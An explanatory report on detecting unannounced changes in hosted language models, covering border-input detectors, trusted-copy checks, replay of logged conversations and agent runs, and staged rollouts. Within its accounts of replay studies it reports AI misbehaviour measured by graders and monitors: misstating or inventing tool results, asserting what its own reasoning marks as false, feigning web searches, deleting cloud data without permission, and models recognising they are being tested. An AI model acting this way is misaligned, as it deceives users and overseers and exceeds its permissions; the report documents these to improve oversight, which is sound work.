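Most services don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity from ordinary output. It uses **border inputs**, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied or nearly tied as the most likely first token of the response. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that a prompt that used to produce two different first tokens now produces only one.

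Their main theorem concerns how easily any test can detect a small change in the weights. Let $h$ be the direction of the change and $k$ the number of tokens that share the highest score. The signal-to-noise ratio, $\text{SNR}^2(h)$, compares the resulting shift in output probabilities with the randomness of sampling. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero,

$$\text{SNR}^2(h) \to \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k = 1 \\ \infty & \text{if } k \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

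The second line holds for almost every direction $h$. It fails only when the change moves all the tied scores by the same amount, which leaves the tie intact. Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition because detection becomes either nearly impossible or extremely easy.

With only two candidate tokens, the reason is easy to see. If their scores differ by $g$, the leading token has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g/T})$. A small change $\epsilon$ in the gap moves $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\epsilon/T$, while a single sample has variance $p(1-p)$. The squared shift divided by the variance is therefore

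$$\text{SNR}^2 \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,\epsilon^2$$

The number of samples needed falls in proportion as the factor in front of $\epsilon^2$ rises:

| Temperature | Factor for an exact tie | Factor for a gap of one point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0000008 |

At temperature 1, the two prompts are about equally useful. At 0.1, the tied prompt needs roughly 5,500 times fewer samples.

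This also matters for golden probes, because many teams run them at temperature 0 to get stable results. If the model clearly favours one answer to a probe, it will keep giving that answer until a change is large enough to make a different token the most likely, so the probe is almost useless for detecting small changes. Probes with long answers are more sensitive than this suggests, because the theorem concerns a single token and a long answer has many points where the top two tokens might be nearly tied.

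In theory, exact ties should almost never occur. In practice, computers round the scores, which makes some of them equal, and variation between runs can flip others that are nearly equal. B3IT finds such prompts by trial and error:

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows.
2. Keep five prompts that have produced more than one first token.
3. Send each of the five another 50 times to record how often each token appears.
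4. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the results with the record.

The simplest comparison raises an alarm if any token appears in only one of the two sets of samples. With so few new samples, this rule would cause too many false alarms. A prompt split evenly between two tokens has a 25% chance of giving the same one three times in a row, so at least one of five such prompts would cause a false alarm 76% of the time. In their experiments, the researchers instead averaged the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares) across prompts. An evenly split prompt scores 0.5 if all its new samples are the same token. If the model hasn't changed, all five prompts score 0.5 only about once in a thousand checks.

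### Sensitivity and cost

The researchers who developed log-probability tracking also built TinyChange, a benchmark that compares detectors on open models altered by graded amounts. It fine-tunes a model on one to several hundred conversations, deletes a fraction of its weights, or adds random noise to them. Detectors are scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a higher value to a randomly chosen altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

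The first test used 290 altered versions of five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap considerably, so the overall advantage in detection is uncertain, though the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking was also much better at detecting the smallest alterations. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of the weights, while the thresholds for reliable detection were about 6% with the algebra questions and 50% with model equality testing.

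Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models and a wider range of alterations. It reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while a temperature-0 version of model equality testing reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 for $67. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when a model had been fine-tuned on only a single conversation.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they involve different models and the prices cover different amounts of testing. B3IT's $2.20 pays for a complete check of 15 requests every hour. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting the ten new samples used in the benchmark takes ten hours. Four researchers worked on both papers, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison.

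All the detectors in the first test struggled with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper's explanation is that the LoRA updates were tiny. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The benchmark used a very low learning rate and at most 512 examples, so a LoRA update that a provider thought worth deploying would probably be larger and easier to detect. But this is a guess, and a small LoRA update may have occurred even if a detector finds no change.

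### What the detectors found on live services

In 2025, the log-probability team sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them involved models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

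The live monitor was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. It reported a change only if $S$ rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.0. A difference of 1.0 in log probability means a token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The monitor also compared each day with the one before, so it could have missed an update that reached the servers gradually over several weeks. The 37 changes are therefore probably an undercount, though some of them may be harmless. On one endpoint at the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

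None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alarm. This fits the suspicion that most changes in its backend fingerprint barely affect the output, although the alarm threshold would also have missed modest shifts.

In B3IT's shorter live trial, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 endpoints for border inputs, found some on 53 and checked those endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. In one case, the provider's changelog confirms the cause. Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on January 29, 2026.

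Two other alarms concerned the same DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on January 23. The researchers suggest that the other two hosts may have done something similar, but neither confirmed this. The trial shows that B3IT can detect when a whole model is replaced on a live service, but it produced no confirmed example of a subtle change. The trial's four-day rule would also have excluded any brief fault.

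### Limits on what a detector can register

Access is the most immediate limit. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter also stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens, which makes one-token checks more expensive.

Border inputs are more widely available, but not on every endpoint. In a later search of 131 mostly inexpensive endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of them. In the earlier search, they found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API but none on Amazon Bedrock after about 15,000 requests. Many endpoints seemed to treat a temperature of exactly 0 as a special case, which may explain some of the failures to find border inputs.

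Models that reason before they answer are also harder to test with B3IT, which uses the first token a model produces. For these models, that token is part of the reasoning, so B3IT can use it only if the API returns the reasoning. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid it.

A detector also responds to harmless changes. New chips or faster software can shift the probabilities slightly without users noticing. A one-token check can also miss changes that users would notice, because some of them don't affect the first token. For example, it would probably miss the change if a provider shortened answers by raising the probability of the token that ends them.

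Rare routing faults remain hard to find. If a service sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, there is only an 11% chance that at least one of 15 independently routed requests will reach one. Even then, a single odd token would not be evidence of a fault, because the prompt was chosen for its variable output. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognize a repeated "x" as a probe and answer it from the old model.

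Finally, the detector tests only the endpoint it queries. A request sent directly to a model's API bypasses an application's system prompt, search index and conversation history, so it can't reveal changes in them.

### Checking against a trusted copy

When the weights are public, a tester can go further and check a provider's output token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed the prompt and the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model. In one pass, this gives the scores that the copy would have assigned at every position. Much serving software picks a token by adding a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature, to each score $z_i$ and taking the highest total. If both sides use the same random seed, they draw the same numbers, and the tester can measure how far the provider's token $t$ fell short of the one the copy would have picked:

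$$\delta = \max_i (z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

The margin is zero when the tokens agree, which happened more than 98% of the time with a correctly configured provider. Averaging over many tokens reveals small, systematic deviations. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting that only the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8-bit precision was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At temperature 0 the random term disappears, so a tester can check any host of an open model without the host's cooperation.

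Harmless differences in hardware and software also limit this check. Karvonen and colleagues calibrated it on several types of chip and serving set-up that they considered acceptable. For one of their three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this widened the range of normal results so much that the average margin could no longer distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Switching between two standard software libraries changed the results about as much as the 8-bit memory setting did. Both libraries run the same model, so it is up to the user whether to call that difference a fault. A tester who knows the provider's hardware can match it and regain most of the sensitivity.

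Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can compare a reseller's model with the developer's official API. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask questions about obscure numerical facts that the official model answers consistently, including some it consistently gets wrong. They measure how often the official model disagrees with its own earlier answers, then test whether the reseller's model disagrees with those answers more often. Across 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which a model was replaced by one from the same or a cheaper price tier. It also found that seven of 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms were inconsistent with the official model.

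Fang and colleagues designed the method to ignore differences in system prompts, temperature and serving software. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, or in 30 more under varied configurations. With no false alarms in 46 independent trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. Tolerating these differences makes the method useful alongside a sensitive detector such as B3IT. If B3IT raises an alarm and this method doesn't, the provider has probably made a smaller change than replacing the whole model.

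### Diagnosing an alarm

Running a change detector alongside golden probes narrows down the cause, because the two respond to different things. There are four possible combinations:

| Detector | Probe score | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Changed | New weights, lower precision or a serving fault | Rerun both, then try a pinned reference and a second host |
| Alarm | Stable | Harmless infrastructure change, small update, or a change that the probes don't cover | Rerun the detector, then add probes for untested behaviour |
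| Silent | Changed | New system prompt, tools, settings or judge | Rerun the probes, rescore old answers, then restore the old prompt and remove new lines |
| Silent | Stable | No change, or one that is small, rare or elsewhere | Check the detector on a known change, then test other routes |

The first step in most cases is to rerun the test with fresh samples, since either result may be due to chance (how often depends on the alarm thresholds). If the result doesn't recur, there may still have been a brief fault, so it's worth keeping the time and raw output of the first run.

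A pinned reference is a version that should not have changed, such as a dated snapshot. Suppose a team calls a model by its general name and its score falls by six points. If the snapshot that the name used to point to still scores as before, the name probably points to a new model now. If the snapshot's score has also fallen by six points, the cause is something the two share, such as the serving software, the team's own application or the judge.

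Testing the model on a second host separates some of these causes. Two of Anthropic's three bugs in August 2025 never reached Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A team whose scores fell on Anthropic's API but held steady on Bedrock could have ruled out its own prompt and judge, and suspected Anthropic's servers. The team would need earlier results from both hosts, because hosts can differ permanently even when neither has changed.

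When an alarm fires but the probe score stays stable, new hardware is a common explanation. There may also be a real decline smaller than the probes' minimum detectable change, or a change in behaviour the probes don't test. For example, a set of factual questions might well have shown no change in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. If probes for tone, refusals and other behaviour missing from the original set also hold steady, the team can record the date and carry on without a rollback.

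**The detector is silent, but the score has changed.** All three Claude Code changes in spring 2026 would probably have produced this pattern, because a one-letter request to the model's API would have bypassed the altered product. Rescoring stored answers with the current judge shows whether a change in the judge caused the difference. If it didn't, the team can run a second detector through the application, using border inputs found with the system prompt in place. If that detector raises an alarm while the one on the bare API stays silent, the cause is probably the prompt or the software around the model.

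If restoring the old system prompt brings the score back, the next step is to find which new line lowered it. The direct method is to rerun the probes with each new line removed in turn. Without pairing, confirming a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,770 runs on each side, so testing 16 new lines separately would take about 30,000 runs, including the comparison runs with the full prompt. Removing half of the remaining suspect lines at each step would take four rounds and about 9,000 runs.

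Halving works if a single line is at fault. If either of two lines is enough to lower the score, removing only one leaves the score low, so the team would do better to add the new lines to the old prompt one at a time. An outside auditor usually can't do any of this, because they can't see or edit the prompt.

If the detector raises no alarm and the score is stable, the team should confirm that the detector works before relying on this result, for example by pointing it at a different snapshot to see whether it raises an alarm. The team can then repeat the checks from other accounts and regions, and in sessions with some history. After any confirmed change, it also has to search for new border inputs, on which the model is nearly tied between tokens, because most of the old ones will have settled on a single token and would barely respond to the next small update.

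## Replaying recorded conversations and agent runs

An operator's logs contain many sessions with long histories, unusual settings and real tool results, which are hard for testers to invent. In a frozen replay, the tested version receives one of these sessions up to a chosen point and writes the next reply. The result depends on how much of the original situation the log contains, since the test software has to fill in whatever is missing.

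### From logs to a replay

A replay of a chat system or an agent goes roughly like this:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. Remove personal details before storing anything, but keep the structure. If a customer number becomes 5001 in one place, it should become 5001 everywhere, or later lookups won't match.
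3. Save the state that the system had at that point: the system prompt, settings, tool definitions, retrieved documents, tool results, memory and the time of each event.
4. Have both the current and the candidate version write several replies to each message in the same test environment.
5. Score both sets of replies with the same scorer.

Generating fresh replies from the current version separates differences between the versions from differences between the test environment and the live service. Comparing the candidate's replies only with the recorded ones would mix the two. Comparing the current version's fresh replies with the recorded ones also serves as a null test of the replay. A team looking for unannounced drift, with no candidate to test, can replay the same recordings every week or so and compare the results with the first run.

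Logs are often less complete than they look. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on made-up compliance and data-repair tasks. The logs listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent that setting, so the models had run at the provider's default. For cases with changing decisions, the software had rewritten the logs with empty lists in place of the tool results. When it couldn't find a decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default that looked the same as a real decision. Saving the exact request sent and the raw answer avoids all three problems.

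The scorer also has to compare the right part of a run. In the data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a record contained a negative trade price. All three runs quarantined the record, but only one also called the tool that alerts a human. Scoring only the final decision would have missed that difference. Nothing had changed between the attempts, so a different sequence of calls in a single replay is weak evidence of drift. Full agreement also becomes less likely as the number of attempts grows. If a system makes its usual decision 90% of the time and one other decision the rest of the time, three attempts all agree in 73% of cases, and eight attempts all agree in only 43%.

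### Replays that never run the model

Some tools described as replay return the model's stored outputs instead of calling the model again. This makes a test free and perfectly repeatable, but the test covers only the software around the model.

A test that replays every stored output can't detect changes to an agent's tools. In one of six example incidents in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a user asks to sell about $1,000 of stock, and the trading tool reads the figure as 1,000 shares and sells about $190,000 worth. The fix is a cap inside the tool, but a test that replays the tool's stored output reports the bad trade whether or not anyone has added the cap. Chawla and Koul therefore let the tester choose which steps run live and which return recorded results. They made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, of which 82 changed what a tool did on the recorded input. With the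 tools running live, the tests detected 51 of the 82, and the other 31 affected only details that the tests ignored on purpose. With every output stored, the tests detected none. The incidents used a simple stand-in for the model, so the study doesn't show how well the method copes with a real model's randomness.

To detect drift in the model, a tester has to run the model live and keep the rest fixed. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this a mock replay. The new model receives the recorded tool results, and a report compares its conclusions with the old model's at each step. Even then, a hosted model may have changed since the recording. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment and does not guarantee an identical answer.

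### OpenAI's forecasts from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests whether frozen replay can predict how a new model will behave in use. OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, they took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They then used GPT-5 to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same graders on real GPT-5.4 traffic.

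The researchers registered their first forecasts before the release. They then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts in April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. These are five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
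| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate of this behaviour was 21 times too low, the largest error in the study. The forecast for invented tool results correctly predicted that their rate would triple.

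Replay was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted seven. Overall, though, assuming that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2 gave forecasts about as good as replay's, and replay came closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. Replay's forecasts correlated strongly with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but a forecast of no change would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

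To find the source of the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. This splits the forecast error into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{replay on GPT-5.2's conversations}}{\text{replay on GPT-5.4's conversations}}}_{\text{effect of using old conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{replay on GPT-5.4's conversations}}{\text{actual rate}}}_{\text{effect of the test environment}}$$

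The second factor caused most of the large errors. With a perfect test environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replay generated replies with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. A team with limited time should therefore probably first make its replay environment match production.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates that differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5. To predict what would change, OpenAI compared a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of GPT-5.5, so that faults common to both would partly cancel out. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software. Checking old forecasts requires either keeping the old replay software or rerunning the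 old conversations through the new version.

Replayed chats look much more like real use than most tests do. The researchers had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify whether each transcript came from an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests. The tested model's reasoning almost never mentioned an alignment test in either real or replayed chats.

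A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. After the release, the researchers searched about 700,000 samples of real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed their audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample. After allowing for chance and for several new kinds of misbehaviour at once, they could rule out only problems more frequent than about one in 35,000. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this in the estimate, but that wouldn't help with dangers that only a new feature creates.

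Outside auditors have no access to such logs, but they can replay public conversations. The researchers tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. That is accurate enough to rank risks roughly, at least for chat.

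### After the first different reply

Suppose a user asks for help with a printer, the old version asks which operating system they use, and the user answers "Windows". If the new version gives instructions for both Windows and Mac straight away, the recorded answer no longer fits. Most replays avoid this problem by scoring one reply and then returning to the recorded conversation for the next test.

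Returning to the recording after each turn hides differences that build up. If the new version has a 5% chance of changing the conversation's course at each turn, 64% of conversations will have changed course after 20 turns, but the replay will measure a 5% difference at every turn. The replay also gives the new version a history written by the old one, and a model may well continue in the same tone.

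In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve forecasts. This may not hold for behaviour that takes time to develop. In Kirgis and colleagues' study of delusional conversations, two versions of ChatGPT reinforced delusions about equally at first but diverged later. In tests covering mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI now has another model play the user and respond to what the tested version writes. The simulated user is deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

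Agents diverge sooner, because each tool call is another chance to do something the log doesn't cover. For example, a customer might have asked a shop's refund agent on 23 May to return headphones. The old version looked up the order, saw that the headphones had arrived on 3 May and cost €80, and issued a refund. The new version looks up the same order but then asks for the shop's return policy, which the old version never did, so the log has no result for that call. Looking up the policy now would give a different answer than in May, because the shop has since extended its return period from 14 days to 30.

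| What the test does | What the new version receives | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the unmatched call | Nothing | How often, and where, the new version leaves the recorded path |
| Returns an error | "Policy unavailable" | How the new version copes with a broken tool |
| Calls the real tool today | The 30-day policy | Behaviour with current data, which differ from May's |
| Calls the tool on a saved copy of May's data | The 14-day policy | Behaviour in the original situation |
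| Has another model invent a reply | A plausible policy, perhaps 30 days | Behaviour if the invented policy were real |

With May's data, the new version would find that the request was six days late and probably refuse it, showing that the old version was wrong to pay. With today's policy or an invented 30-day one, it would issue the refund, and the replay would show no change. Calling real tools could also send the customer a second €80. A saved copy is the best option here, but it works only if someone made one and the test resets it after every run that changes it.

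Whichever option a team chooses, it needs to decide in advance how to handle unmatched calls, as Khatchadourian recommends. Chawla and Koul's software stops with an error if an agent calls a recorded step more or fewer times than in the recording. But it matches calls by name and count, so if a new version looked up two orders in the opposite sequence, each lookup would return the other order's details.

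OpenAI uses a model to simulate tools for its coding agent, Codex, because a run can involve hundreds of tool calls and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The simulating model can consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a judge model saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

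For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, using both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. OpenAI had earlier used replay to predict that Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and it saw a rise of similar size when it monitored Sol's internal use. That comparison is a useful check on the method because it involves real agent runs, though OpenAI didn't publish the figures behind it.

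The simulated work was less convincing to the models than replayed chat was. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI gives more weight to the pairwise test, in which Sol mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. But this test measures what Sol can tell from a transcript, and Astra may have noticed other things while working. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags.

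Recorded traffic also contains only what people asked the old system. If an assistant gains the ability to edit video, last month's logs will contain almost no requests to edit video. The new version's behaviour also prompts requests that are missing from the logs. People ask more about sources when the assistant explains them, and try more often to persuade it when it refuses more requests. Privacy choices leave gaps too. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts cover none of these. Using the most recent logs helps with gradual shifts in use, but testing new kinds of request still requires hand-written probes.

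### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. It eventually traced them to changes in reasoning effort, reasoning history and the system prompt. These changes also affected the related Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the model's API. Each change reached different users on different dates, so the combined effect looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its staff's own use of Claude Code.

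Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately. It had launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to high, and some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4 and announced the change in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, so Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

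A replay would have revealed this change only if it preserved whether each user had chosen an effort level or accepted the default, and then ran the session through Claude Code so that the program filled in the new default. The logged requests already specified "high", so resending them would have shown no difference. Anthropic knew about the small loss but misjudged how much users would mind, so detection wasn't the main difficulty.

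The bug in the reasoning history came from a change meant to save money and time. A server temporarily stores the processed form of a conversation so that it needn't process everything again at each turn. After an hour's idleness that copy is gone, so Anthropic decided to drop old reasoning from the conversation at that point and send less text. The program was supposed to do this once, but it did it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the server from reusing its stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached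 their usage limits sooner.

The bug went live on March 26, and human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff all failed to catch it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code with the surrounding code as context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

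A replay could have caught this fault only if it preserved the time between messages and the earlier reasoning, and ran the public version of Claude Code with the same experiments switched on as users had. The test could move the program's clock forward instead of waiting an hour. The replay would also have had to continue for several turns, because the program was meant to drop old reasoning on the first turn after the break, and the fault showed only later. OpenAI's procedure regenerates a single reply, so it would have missed the fault even if the sample had included many idle sessions.

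Anthropic added the brevity instruction on April 16 alongside Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The instruction limited final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 words. The first evaluations missed the harm. Anthropic found it during the investigation by removing lines from the system prompt and running the broader set of evaluations, which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20 and says it caused the harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

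A replay would have needed the full system prompt that users received, including those other changes, and coding tasks with tests to score the finished code. It would also have had to start each task from the beginning. Sessions recorded before April 16 contain the longer notes that the model used to write between tool calls. If a replay had started halfway through one of these sessions, the model under the new limit could have benefited from reading those notes, and the instruction would probably have looked less harmful than it was.

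Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public. It has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to use longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence. It says users made it possible to find the faults by sending reports through the product or posting reproducible examples online.

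### Systems with memory

The Claude Code bug depended on something that happened earlier in the same session. Many assistants also keep notes from one session to the next, so a long-time user may get different answers than a tester with a new account would. A probe that always uses a fresh account tests the system with an empty memory, which few regular users have.

Saving a copy of the memory with each recording solves part of the problem. Suppose a user mentioned in January that she is allergic to penicillin, and the old version saved a note about it. Replaying a question she asked in June, with the note in place, shows whether the new version uses it. But the new version might have written only "has an allergy" in January. To check, the test has to replay the January session, let the new version write its own note, and then ask the June question. Each extra session gives the replay another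 chance to diverge from the recording, so this is practical only for a few histories. Test accounts with a fixed set of past conversations are a substitute that takes less work.

Memory can also change between the recording and the replay, for example if a note expires. The practitioner blog post *The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust* (tianpan.co) sensibly recommends marking recordings that depend on memory, tool side effects or outside services, and reporting their results separately.

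A system that updates its weights while people use it would be even harder to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes this kind of learning from stored memory, because an operator can delete a harmful note but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from a model's weights. In one of its scenarios, a coding assistant learns from users who object to a refusal and turn out to have good reasons. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, without any attack or released update. According to the post, leading models did not yet learn this way at scale in January 2026.

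Frozen replay could still measure such drift if the operator saved a copy of the weights at release and at regular intervals afterwards. Running the same recordings on each copy would show how far the system had moved from the version that evaluators tested. The Initiative suggests setting a limit on that distance, re-evaluating any system that exceeds it, and logging what the system learns. The replay should run on a copy that can't learn from it, because a system that trains on its own tests may learn to pass them. If each customer's copy learned separately, the team would also have to sample many copies.

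## Running old and new versions side by side

A frozen replay tests a candidate version on past conversations. A team that can run the old and new versions side by side can also compare them on current requests, and eventually on real users. Teams usually do this in stages, and each stage brings the test closer to ordinary use but exposes more people to any faults.

| Stage | What it adds | Main cost | Who bears the risk | When to stop or roll back |
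|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual run on test items | A comparison item by item | At least two answers per item, more to measure chance | Nobody outside the team | A critical item fails repeatedly, or the pass rate falls by more than an agreed margin |
| Shadow deployment | Current requests, live timing and server load | A second answer to every copied request, and stand-ins for tools | Users, if their data leaks or the copy acts on real accounts | The candidate gives unsafe answers or attempts actions that the old version avoids |
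| Canary release | Users' reactions and later turns | Close monitoring, and a slower launch | The small group that gets the new version | One confirmed severe harm, or a failure rate above a preset limit |
| Wider release in steps | More kinds of user and rarer failures | More delay | A growing share of users | The same limits, which more data make easier to test |

### Keeping an old version

All these comparisons need both versions. If a provider replaces a hosted model under the same name, a customer can't run a side-by-side test without access to the old version. For an open model, that access can come from a copy of the weights on the customer's own servers. For a closed model, it usually comes from a dated snapshot, though the provider may retire the snapshot or change the software that serves it. Stored answers also help, but only for questions that someone asked before the change.

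A comparison can also miss a change that affects both versions. Suppose a company is testing two system prompts on the same hosted model when the provider updates the model. Both pass rates might fall by 5 points while the difference between them stays at zero. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's books on site reliability engineering, therefore recommends also checking absolute measures of service quality. For an AI system, a daily run of golden probes can provide these measures.

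When a provider announces a new version and keeps the old one available for a while, customers can choose when to switch. Chishti and colleagues propose a "compatibility gate", which compares the results in each risk category with a threshold and triggers a review if any category falls short. They admit to setting the thresholds in their trial by intuition.

### How often the versions disagree

The **disagreement rate** is the share of items on which two versions get different results. Suppose a team runs both versions on the same 1,000 items, and each version answers 800 correctly. If 40 items went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the disagreement rate is 8% even though accuracy is unchanged.

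McNemar's test, a standard paired test of net change, uses only the items on which the versions disagree. If $b$ items got worse and $c$ got better, its statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-40)^2}{80} = 0$$

A net change of zero in accuracy is the least significant result possible. The update would even pass an equivalence test, since the 90% interval for the change runs only from −1.5 to +1.5 points. Yet if each item is one user's request, 40 users now get a wrong answer where they used to get a right one, and the gains of 40 other users don't help them.

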